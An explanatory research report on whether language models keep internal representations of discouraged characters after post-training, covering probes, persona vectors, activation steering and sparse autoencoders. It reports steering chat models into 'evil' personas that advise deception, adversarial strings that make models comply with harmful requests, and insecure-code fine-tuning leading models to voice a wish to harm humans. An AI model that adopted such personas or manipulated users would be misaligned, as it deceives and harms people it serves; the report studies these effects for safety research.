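# Do Representations of Discouraged Characters Survive Post-Training in Language Models?

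## How does a language model represent a character, and what does post-training change?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from a huge corpus of books, news, code and forum posts, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a product that answers users' questions and makes the Assistant, a helpful character, the model's default speaker.

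The corpus contains many other speakers, including swindlers, bullies and fictional villains. In this report, a character is a speaker with recognizable traits whose text a model can predict. A discouraged character is one that post-training makes the model less likely to speak as. Researchers who examine assistants after post-training still find patterns of internal activity that correspond to an "evil" or "toxic" character, and they can make the assistant write like that character by amplifying the pattern. The assistant may use these patterns only to recognize such characters, so their presence does not show that it would readily act as one in ordinary use.

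### Why predicting text means tracking the speaker

The pretraining objective doesn't mention speakers, but who is speaking is often the best clue to what comes next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he has been pursuing the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to track what Linda believes separately from what David wants. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across a speaker's documents, and points out that inferring them makes that speaker's text easier to predict.

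In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small recurrent network on a synthetic encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. The encyclopedia had 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no author labels. A simple classifier identified the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, the network wrote A-type statements 89% of the time. Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is not an A-type author but acts like one given the right internal state. The network was never trained to avoid A-type authors, so the experiment does not show what such training does to the representation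 of a discouraged character.

Full-sized models have machinery for this too. *Inherited Heads* (2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, in three audio models built on text-only language models. For each audio model, the experimenters used the text-only model (or, in one case, a relative of it) to find the hundred heads that best tracked speakers in a written version of the task. When they boosted the same hundred heads in the audio models, the models described the speaker the experimenters had chosen, out of six, on 95.0%, 85.0% and 80.8% of trials. Guessing would give 16.7%. Boosting a random hundred gave 12.5%, 45.0% and 15.0%, and the second of these results shows why random controls are needed.

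### What each stage of post-training adjusts

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the overall effect of post-training with one prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and calendar trivia, as a scraped web page might. The post-trained model Tülu 3 405B gives only the name and the dates in office.

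Post-training usually has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but applies it only to example dialogues, adjusting the model token by token toward answering in the Assistant's format. Preference training compares whole responses, using pairs in which one is better than the other, so the pairs also provide evidence about what to avoid. The older method trains a separate reward model and then runs reinforcement learning against its scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems in areas such as mathematics, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

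These stages affect discouraged characters to different degrees. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tracked the open model OLMo-3-7B through each stage. SFT weakened only the impolite trait, DPO weakened the "evil" and sycophantic traits, and RLVR had little further effect.

All of these objectives score text, not the model's internal activity, so training can succeed by making a villain's lines improbable in chats without deleting whatever the model uses to represent villains. Whether training also deletes that representation is an empirical question, and researchers have different expectations. Marks and colleagues hold that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training elicits and refines one of them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a view that the Assistant is assembled from fragments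 of many speakers and inherits values from those fragments, including some nobody intended. Lambert thinks the idea that post-training only draws out what is already there fits light post-training recipes better than the compute-heavy ones at the frontier. Post-training used only about 5% of DeepSeek R1's compute, but that share has been growing across the field. If Lambert is right, results from open models with light post-training may not carry over to the largest systems.

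### The residual stream and directions in it

Current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process every token of the text. At each token position the model keeps a running list of d numbers, often several thousand, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds to it:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the list after layer ℓ, Attn is the attention step that brings in information from other positions, h′_ℓ is the list after the attention output is added, and MLP is a step that transforms each position separately. Because layers add to the list instead of replacing it, information added by an early layer can remain available to later ones. The numbers in h, called activations, change with every text, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends.

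A list of d numbers is also a point in a d-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space. The projection of an activation h onto a direction u of length one measures how far h lies along u. It is written u·h and computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results. The linear representation hypothesis holds that some concepts correspond to directions, so that a larger projection means more of the concept, and adding the direction to the activation pushes the output toward that concept. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples. Models probably also represent more concepts than they have dimensions. If so, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and a projection onto one of them picks up a little of others.

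Characters seem to fit this picture reasonably well. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) had models play more than 275 roles, recorded the mean activations for each, and found the direction along which the roles differed most. Bards and tricksters were toward one end and engineers and analysts toward the other, with the default Assistant at the extreme of the engineers' side. Marks and colleagues report that the same axis exists in the base versions of these models, where it appears to encode Assistant-like humans. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters could pass those characters' traits to the Assistant, which suggests that the Assistant and the characters share representations.

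### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations. The linear kind computes

ŷ = g(w·h + b)

where w is a direction, b is a constant, and g squashes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. To probe for a villain, one collects activations from text where a villain speaks and from text where someone else does, labels them, and fits w and b. If the probe then sorts new examples correctly, the character is decodable at that layer, whether or not the model does anything with the information.

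### Persona vectors and steering

A persona vector needs no classifier, only two averages:

v = mean(h | trait expressed) − mean(h | trait not expressed)

The method in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) starts from a trait's name and a plain description. An automated pipeline writes prompts that bring the trait out and prompts that suppress it, the model answers under both, and the difference between its mean activations in the two cases is the vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, for 100 responses per trait. When asked what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet, for instance, the "evil" character advises keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty. A second model scored every response for the trait and for coherence, and only those above a threshold on both went into the averages. The method therefore works only on a model that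 will produce some text in character when told to.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and averaged the activations from the fiftieth token on. The resulting vectors tracked whichever emotion was relevant at each point in the text, but did not by themselves track any one person's state. A high reading for anger may therefore reflect the emotion of someone the text describes rather than that of the character about to speak.

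Steering means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes:

h ← h + c·v

A positive c pushes the model toward the trait, and a negative c pushes it away. In Lambert's sketch of an "evil" vector, the model gives slightly less ethical advice at c = 0.5, gives advice that includes manipulation and deception at 1.5, and produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. The same c can have different effects in different models, because activations differ in size. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore replace c·v with c·μ·v/‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v and μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer. With this scaling, c = 0.5 means a push half as long as a typical activation.

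### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model had only two numbers in its residual stream. Two responses in the voice of a villain give the activations (3, 6) and (5, 4), with mean (4, 5). Two ordinary responses give (0, 1) and (2, 1), with mean (1, 1). The persona vector is the difference:

v = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4)

The difference between the two means, (3, 4), has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the unit vector in its direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). The villain's mean has a projection onto u of 0.6×4 + 0.8×5 = 6.4, and the ordinary mean has a projection of 1.4. A threshold halfway between them, at 3.9, classifies all four responses correctly and would serve as a simple linear probe.

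Now a new prompt arrives and produces the activation h = (1, 2). Its projection is 0.6×1 + 0.8×2 = 2.2, close to the ordinary responses, so the villain's direction is barely active. Steering with c = 1 gives

h + v = (1, 2) + (3, 4) = (4, 6)

and the projection jumps to 7.2, higher than the villain's own mean. With c = 0.5 it would be 4.7, already past the cut. The part of h perpendicular to v stays as it was. The jump is the length of v times c, whatever the prompt said: the researcher put the extra signal there.

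### Sparse autoencoders

To build a probe or a persona vector, someone has to pick the trait in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such choice. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. It has an encoder, which reads the activation, and a decoder, which writes it back:

z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)  
ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

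ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Each entry of z is the strength of one latent (many papers say "feature"), and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. Standard training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty keeps most latents at zero. For example, suppose three latents in two dimensions have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or 5 times the third, with a penalty of 5λ. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, so training favors the third latent alone because its penalty is lower.

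Researchers name a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most, and they steer the model with it by adding a multiple of its decoder column to h. The names call for some caution because, as Barez and colleagues note, SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn substantially different latents.

Marks and colleagues report that an SAE trained on a base model typically still works on the post-trained version, which is consistent with the two models sharing most of their directions. They add that representations inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the overlap look larger than it is.

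### Four findings to keep apart

In the two-dimensional example the probe sorts every response, the direction is nearly silent on the new prompt, and steering drives the reading up regardless. None of those numbers gives the probability that the model will write as the villain in an ordinary chat. Experiments on discouraged characters report four different things:

1. The character can be decoded: a probe separates activations on its text from activations on other text.
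2. Its direction is active now: the current, unedited activation has a high projection onto it.
3. Adding the direction changes the output: the text moves toward the character when a researcher edits the activations.
4. The model speaks as the character unaided: text alone, with no edited activations, leads it to write in that voice.

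## When does a surviving representation count as support for a character, and when only as knowledge of it?

A probe result or a successful steering run doesn't show whether post-training left the model with residual support for a discouraged character or only knowledge of it. The model has residual support if, in some text context and with no edited activations, it still gives a non-negligible probability to speaking as the character. Knowledge of the character lets the model recognize, describe or predict the character as someone other than itself. A model that flags an email as the work of a swindler has the knowledge. If some conversation leads the same model to start swindling the user in its own turn, it also has the support.

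### How small a probability counts as none

The word "non-negligible" is needed because the probability never reaches zero. A language model's last step, the softmax, always turns finite token scores into probabilities above zero, so every villain's speech keeps some tiny probability, whatever the training. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *The Invisible Leash?* when they asked whether RLVR makes a model lose solutions that its base model could find. They counted a question as accessible only if the chance of a correct response was above a chosen threshold ε.

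The same idea works for characters. Let s(x) be the probability that the model's response to context x is in character, according to some judge. The model supports the character at threshold ε, over a set of contexts X, if

s(x) > ε for at least one x in X.

A claim that training removed a character is incomplete until it gives ε, X, the judge and the sampling settings.

The number of samples matters too. The character appears at least once in n responses to x with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If 1,000 responses contain no villain, s could still be about 0.3%, because a rate of 0.3% would produce that result 5% of the time. Small samples can also reverse a comparison between two models. On a leg-counting task, the RLVR-trained model that Wu and colleagues studied solved 28% of questions in one attempt and its base model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts per question, the base model solved 40% and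 the trained model 30%. These were puzzles, but small samples could mislead a tester in the same way about a character that rarely appears.

How low ε should be depends on how many people use the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can behave well in a small beta test and still misbehave when it handles billions of requests. A character that appears once in a million responses will probably not show up in a test of a thousand, but would appear about a thousand times in a billion requests. Jones and colleagues also found that the highest probabilities of bad behavior grow predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behavior for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

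### Which contexts count

Choosing X is harder than choosing ε. If X includes a request to copy out a villain's speech, every competent model counts as supporting every character, which makes the term "support" useless.

Fiction is the difficult case because a model produces a villain's words in the first person both when it writes a monologue for a user's novel and when, as the Assistant, it agrees to play Voldemort. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use "persona" for a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits, and treat a role as a thinner layer of behavior on top of a persona. They cite an experiment by Berczi and Kim in which an Assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model that had gone deeper into the character did not. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also identifies a persona by its values, so a person who writes formally at work and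 casually with friends remains one persona as long as those values stay the same. A villainous line is therefore good evidence of support only if the villain's values carry over to requests outside the fiction, such as a later question about the user's own savings.

Text outside the chat format needs separate treatment. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting, the model continued them as part of a programming notebook's metadata, much as a base model might. A post-trained model given half of a bully's forum post may likewise finish the post. In doing so it predicts what someone else would write, which shows knowledge of the character but is little evidence of how the model behaves in its own turns in a conversation. Post-training does affect some text outside those turns, however. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude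 Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making anthrax, also without chat formatting, it changed the subject every time.

### A toy calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. They show why successful steering cannot establish residual support.

Suppose a model gives a villain a prior weight of 10⁻⁶, so that without any special prompt, one response in a million is the villain's. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are easier to work with than probabilities because independent pieces of evidence add. This prior is −13.8 nats in log-odds, and each nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

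A prompt that makes the villain a more plausible speaker adds 10 nats:

−13.8 + 10 = −3.8, a probability of about 2%.

Steering along the villain's direction adds 14 nats:

−13.8 + 14 = 0.2, a probability of about 55%.

We can call this the speaker model, since the villain is still one of its possible speakers. In a second model, the recognizer, the villain has zero weight as a speaker. A prompt can only multiply the villain's odds, so no prompt can raise them above zero. The recognizer can still detect villains in what it reads, and the direction it uses for this also affects its output, perhaps because describing a villain requires a villain's vocabulary. The judge mistakes one in a million of its responses for the villain's, which is the same rate as the speaker model's without a special prompt. Villainous prompts don't change the recognizer's rate, but steering raises it, because steering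 acts on the output through the direction, regardless of which character the model represents as the speaker.

| | Speaker model | Recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| Prompt worth 10 nats | 2% | 0.0001% |
| Steering worth 14 nats | 55% | 55% |

A probe could do equally well on both models, and steering succeeds in both, so only the prompt can distinguish them. If the rate rises to 2%, the model is not a recognizer. A flat rate is less conclusive, because the model may be a recognizer or a speaker model with a much smaller prior for the villain. At a prior of 10⁻¹², the same prompt would raise the villain's probability to only about 2 in 100 million.

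The additive arithmetic has some experimental backing. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that

log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

where b is the model's starting log-odds for a persona, m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. Their main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The prompt contained up to 128 exchanges in which the Assistant answered as, say, a psychopath or a narcissist would, and then asked whether a new statement was something the model would say. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's actual yes-or-no probabilities at 0.98.

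Because b and a·m add, a single steering run measures only their sum, not how likely the character was to begin with, so an experimenter has to vary the prompt as well. The fit is also limited as evidence about characters, because saying yes to a villain's statement is much less than speaking as a villain, and because the formula also fitted a task with no character in it, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for financial news. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

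Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that if a sufficiently distinct ill-behaved component has any weight α above zero in a model, some prompt will bring it out, and the prompt length needed grows only with ln(1/α). They estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 for LLaMA models. It is 13.8 for the toy prior, so the villain there is easier to bring out than such a component in the LLaMA models.

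### Three views of what survives

Marks and colleagues hold that post-training refines one character out of a large cast, a view they call the persona selection model. This suggests something like the speaker model. They also describe a stricter view, "fine-tuning = conditioning", which treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking and shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted it. A character's weight would then fall to zero only if that character could not possibly have produced the example, so a villain who can pass as helpful would become unlikely but stay available.

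The best evidence for this view comes from odd ways that training generalizes. A model that learns to insert security holes into code when nobody asked for them also starts to express a wish to harm humans. This broad hostility doesn't appear when the user in the training prompts asks for insecure code, since a different kind of person would write the same code on request. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play, where praise teaches the child to act and not to bully. They also began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about hiding its secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. That goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and they find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded it.

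Marks and colleagues also discuss results that count against strict conditioning. Strings of near-nonsense, found by automated search, can make a model comply with harmful requests, even though such strings hardly suggest a more compliant speaker. They attribute this to bugs in how the model portrays the Assistant. Some representations appear only after post-training, although in one study these made up less than 1% of the total. The Assistant's preferences can also affect what the model writes for other speakers. In one test, a user's message proposed a coin flip between a dice puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water, and stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with the puzzle's side of the coin 88% of the time and the poison's side 1% of the time. Over many such pairs, the base model typically chose each side about half the time. These findings are still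 compatible with the looser claim that most of the characters remain represented in the model.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotion probes work equally well on base and instruction-tuned models, and presents this as direct support for the persona selection model. The result supports the claim that post-training keeps what pretraining built. But a probe would also work on a model that only recognizes characters, so the result does not show that the model can still speak as any of them. Researchers also cite the finding by Moskvoretskii and colleagues that directions from early in pretraining still steer the finished model, but it has the same limitation.

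The second view holds that these directions should survive even in an ideally trained model, because the model needs them to warn users about a scammer's aims, recognize and refuse disguised harmful requests, and write a convincing murderer in a thriller. On this view, a model without any representation of villains would be less safe, and finding such a representation is no cause for alarm.

An experiment by Beckmann and Butlin gives this view some support. They used a conversation that gradually leads the open model Qwen 3 32B to take on a character they call Aura, which claims to be conscious. While the model was writing, but not while it was reading the user's messages, they held its activations near the Assistant's end of the Assistant axis, the direction that separates the Assistant from other roles. Readings along the axis during the user's messages were almost the same with and without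 this constraint. Beckmann and Butlin infer that the model uses the axis to represent the user during those messages. The experiment covered only one conversation with one model, but it shows how a direction that seems to represent the model's own character could be representing someone else.

This view's claim that persistence is harmless in itself is harder to defend. Beckmann and Butlin argue that training on insecure code cannot plausibly teach a model villainous answers about medicine, politics and dinner guests, so the machinery for those answers must already exist. They add that a light form of fine-tuning can do exactly what steering does, by adding a fixed vector at every token. If they are right, a small training run could turn knowledge of a villain into a disposition to act as one. That would matter to anyone who releases a model for others to fine-tune. But this possibility would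 still not count as residual support in the released model, because fine-tuning produces a different model.

On a third view, knowledge of a character and support for it, meaning the ability to act as that character, differ only in degree. A text predictor learns what swindlers are like largely by learning how their messages continue. If it can predict a swindler's next message well, it can also write that message, and context changes only how likely it is to do so.

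*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) leads naturally to this view. It compares a chatbot to an improviser who has not settled on a part. A chatbot asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions does not fix on one. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues argue that it likewise keeps a distribution over the characters that fit the conversation so far. In their account, none of these characters is the model's true voice, and a user who provokes threats from it has not uncovered a hidden agenda.

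But their argument concerns base models, and they say the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down after fine-tuning. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found evidence of a change after post-training. Post-training typically trains only the Assistant's turns, which could lead a model to process its own lines differently from everyone else's. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat responses and 1.74 on web text. Chat responses might be easier to predict, so they also had five models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model was least uncertain on its own answers, a pattern that the base version of Llama did not show.

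So a post-trained model does seem to distinguish between speaking and reading, which counts against the view that only degrees of probability separate knowledge from support. However, the models also showed the advantage when they played a pirate or a scientist, and might well show it for a villain speaking in the model's own turn. Llama's entropy was still lowest for the default Assistant.

Whether an unused character has "survived" also depends on what a character is. Beckmann and Butlin think there are three serious candidates for a mind in a language model: the model as it runs in one conversation, the stretch of a conversation in which one persona is active, and the set of mechanisms that produce a persona's behavior whenever that persona is active. If a character is a stretch of conversation, a villain that no conversation has brought out does not exist, even if a probe finds a representation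 of it. If a character is a set of mechanisms, it can remain in the model while unused. Mechanisms that only recognize villains would still not be enough, because a villain's mechanisms have to produce its behavior.

The mechanism option works only if personas occupy separate regions of activation space, with real boundaries between them. The evidence for this is partial. In the role-playing experiment that produced the Assistant axis, 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, captured 70% of the variation among roles, so the space is fairly simple, but it could still be continuous. Beckmann and Butlin also consider the limiting case in which training makes every persona except the Assistant inaccessible. A model trained this way would be the recognizer if it could still tell who the villains were. The definition of residual support doesn't require choosing among these options, because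 it depends only on what the model would write.

### Four tests

To show that a discouraged character is still a possible speaker, evidence has to pass tests of use, specificity, reach by text and separability.

The test of use is whether the model's own computation relies on the representation, not just whether it can be read out. G. and Lindsey found orderly curves in Llama's activations that tracked how uncertain it was about the next token, yet pushing the activations along those curves barely changed the uncertainty. A second experiment by Beckmann and Butlin comes closer to showing use. They kept the text of the Aura conversation unchanged but shifted the stored activations from the model's own earlier turns about 15% along the Assistant axis. Asked ten times who it was, the model answered "ghost in the machine" every time with the original activations and "language model" every time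 with the shifted ones. It was apparently picking up its character partly from its own earlier activations. Beckmann and Butlin call the result preliminary, but a modest edit to activations that the conversation itself produced is better evidence of use than a large push along a direction that was inactive.

A direction can pass that test and still track something other than the character, such as harmful topics in general. It might also track the anger of a person in the text, as the emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues did. A specificity test compares readings when the model is about to speak as the villain with readings when it quotes a villain, warns about one or reads a message from one. Only the first should be high. Steering also needs a control that uses a random direction of the same size, because any large disturbance can make a model write strange things.

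Reach by text is the test that separated the two toy models. The experimenter edits no activations, fixes ε and the range of contexts in advance, leaves out requests to copy or perform, and checks whether the villain's values carry over to unrelated questions. Success is strong evidence of support, but failure sets a limit only for the prompts tried. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) go further in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, arguing that prompting alone does not reveal which behaviors a model expresses, hides or resists. They instead audit open models by steering them with persona vectors. Steering is a reasonable next step when prompts fail, but even if it succeeds, the model could still be a recognizer.

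The three views differ most on whether support for a character can be separated from knowledge of it. Suppose a developer trains against a character until no prompt in the chosen range brings it out. If the model can still spot scams, explain how manipulators work and write a decent villain, then support and knowledge were separable in that model, and the remaining directions probably count as knowledge. If every method that removes the disposition also damages the understanding, the view that they differ only in degree becomes much more plausible. Most results will probably fall somewhere between, in which case it would be useful to measure how much of its ability to recognize and depict the character the model loses for each nat by which training lowers the character's log-odds.

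## Do persona vectors for discouraged characters still work in aligned models?

Adding a persona vector for a discouraged character usually makes an aligned chat model write more like that character, but the effect ranges from less than one point to tens of points on a 100-point scale. It depends largely on where the vector comes from. Anthropic's researchers took vectors from the same chat models they steered. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took them from a base model and applied them to its post-trained versions. Zeng and colleagues had to take an "evil" vector from a different model, because the aligned model they wanted to test refused to play the character.

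### Vectors from the chat model itself

Anthropic demonstrated its pipeline on two open chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each trait, the pipeline generates five instructions to show the trait, five to show its opposite, and 40 questions, half for building the vector and half for testing it. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) reran the procedure and sampled ten answers per instruction-question pair, which gave 1,000 answers in character and 1,000 out of character before the usual filtering for trait and coherence.

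Adding the "evil" vector made the models Anthropic tested start talking about unethical acts. The sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent facts. The researchers also varied the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The "evil" vector was active before the model began an evil answer, so the model's activations move in this direction even when no one adds the vector, at least when an instruction calls for it.

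Heyman and Vandeputte used Anthropic's code to measure how well the vectors steer. Stronger steering brings out more of the trait but makes the text less coherent, so they adjusted the strength until coherence averaged 80 out of 100 and then compared trait scores. The scores for "evil", sycophancy and hallucination averaged 74.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 49.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. The steered models answered plain questions and were not told to play a part.

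A written instruction worked better than the vectors, with average scores of 71.6 for Qwen and 95.7 for Llama. When the steered answers had to be as coherent as the prompted ones, the vectors reached only 34.8 and 30.2. Both chat models will therefore usually play these characters on request, though this is only weak evidence of residual support. Because the pipeline requires answers in character, a list of working persona vectors will tend to omit the characters that post-training discouraged most strongly.

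Steering also puts the model in a different state from the one an instruction produces. When Heyman and Vandeputte told Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to be sycophantic, the instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas a persona vector adds the same amount at every token. At the layer where they added a constant vector, the steered model's activations were further from the prompted model's than the unsteered model's were. The gap shrank in later layers, which suggests that the model partly corrects for the added vector.

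Post-training discourages sycophancy and hallucination less thoroughly than "evil". Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, built vectors for these two traits in three chat models and found that the unsteered models already expressed them at levels between 4% and 34%. Subtracting the vectors reduced every level to below 6%, with little loss of coherence except for hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike addition, subtraction tests whether a vector affects behavior the model already shows without steering.

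Tang and colleagues' main experiment raises doubt about what persona vectors represent. Anthropic had proposed adding a persona vector while fine-tuning a model on bad data, so that the model learns less of the trait itself, and then removing the vector. Tang and colleagues did this with data that teaches hallucination, then tested whether the models complied with harmful requests. Attacks from a standard test succeeded 72.3% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned without the vector and 4.4% of the time when the vector was used, yet the hallucination score in the second case was still 77.3%. The hallucination vector had affected refusals much more than hallucination. Each figure comes from a single run, but the other two models showed the same pattern, and Tang and colleagues suggest that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal.

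### Vectors from before post-training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues asked whether a direction learned in pretraining still works after post-training. They tried to build vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at each of 17 checkpoints, which are copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in pretraining. A base model does not reliably follow a system prompt, so they gave it text to continue. For "evil", the text described a man called Alex who sets out to cause suffering, then began a sentence about Alex finding a neighbor's lost wallet. A contrasting text described Alex as kind and ethical, and they computed the vector from the averages over the two sets of continuations.

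At the earliest checkpoints, the model either wrote incoherently or failed to keep Alex in character. The first usable vectors, for every trait except humor, came from the checkpoint at 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.22% of the way through pretraining. Adding the "evil" vector to the model at that checkpoint raised the judge's score for evil text by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. A usable humor vector came later, and humor stayed hard to steer. The method cannot find a direction before the model can write fluently, so the representations may form earlier.

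Two controls make it unlikely that these early effects came from just disturbing the model. One used random directions of the same size. The other kept the same continuations but shuffled the labels that marked them as evil or kind, then recomputed the vector. At the five checkpoints tested, the controls changed trait scores only slightly, and the real vectors had effects three to ten times larger.

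The next step was to add each base-model vector to three post-trained versions of OLMo: the model after SFT, the model after DPO, and the final chat model after RLVR. These models answered 20 neutral questions, ten times each, in their usual chat format. The measure was

Δ = trait score with the vector − trait score without it

The table gives Δ for vectors from the end of pretraining, and the effects of vectors from the base model and the final model, each applied to the model it came from.

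| Trait | Base model, own vector | SFT model, base vector | DPO model, base vector | Final model, base vector | Final model, own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 16.5 | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 19.4 |
| Sycophantic | 16.2 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 20.1 |
| Impolite | 38.1 | 20.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 20.6 |
| Humorous | 5.3 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 8.6 |

The "evil" vector from the base model, which had no post-training, raised the final model's score by 11.3 points. That is more than half the 19.4-point increase from a vector built from the final model's own answers and applied at the same layer and strength. These averages probably hide large differences between answers. In a related test on the base model, "evil" steering added 11.2 points on average with a standard deviation of 26.5, which suggests that many answers hardly changed and a few became very evil.

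Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that even very early vectors still steer the finished model, but for "evil" the early effect can be too small to notice when reading the answers. The vector from 12.6 billion tokens into pretraining raised the final model's score by only 0.09 points, which is statistically significant presumably because the unsteered model scored almost exactly zero on every question. The vector from 210 billion tokens (3.5% of pretraining) raised the score by 5.2 points, but the effect of later vectors fell to 1.0 and reached 8 only near the end of pretraining. Sycophancy transferred better, with the earliest vector adding 4.7 points and the last one 7.1. Impoliteness vectors had no significant effect on the final model until about halfway through pretraining.

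If the direction drifts during pretraining, that would explain the weak early results. The cosine similarity between the earliest vectors and those from the end of pretraining was about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4000, or 0.016, so 0.3 is good evidence that the later direction grew out of the earlier one. But a push of length 1 along the early vector moves the activations only 0.3 along the later one. The rest of the push is perpendicular to the later vector and has length √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95.

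The replication used Apertus-8B, a multilingual model whose first available checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Vectors from the end of pretraining raised the Apertus chat model's sycophancy by 29.8 points and its impoliteness by 28.7, far more than in OLMo. The "evil" vectors had much less effect on the chat model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe those from before 13 trillion tokens as almost ineffective, and their detailed results show that later ones did little better. The last vector added 4.5 points to the chat model's "evil" score, although a weaker push with the same vector added 14.0 in the base model. A few of the earliest vectors added about 9 points, but with a push twice as strong as the one used for the last vector.

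Apertus is therefore the better evidence that post-training can weaken one character in particular, since the other two traits remained easy to steer. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the late "evil" vectors were applied at a lower strength (c = 0.3) than those for sycophancy (0.5) and impoliteness (0.7).

### From a description of Alex to the Assistant's own answers

Moskvoretskii and colleagues took the base-model vectors from activations recorded while the base model continued a third-person account of Alex, then added them to a chat model that was answering users as the Assistant. The vectors still worked, so some of what the base model uses to write about a malicious man must also be able to change what the Assistant says in its own voice. This suggests that models don't represent other people's traits and their own in entirely separate ways. The result also fits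 the similarity between the character spaces of base and chat models, and the earlier finding that the Assistant can pick up traits from stories about people.

In further tests on the base model, Moskvoretskii and colleagues built two more "evil" vectors, one from short dialogues in which Alex speaks and one from stories. The three vectors had pairwise cosines below 0.5, so there is no single "evil" direction. Yet each vector raised the "evil" score in all three formats, and the increase was significant in eight of the nine combinations of vector and format.

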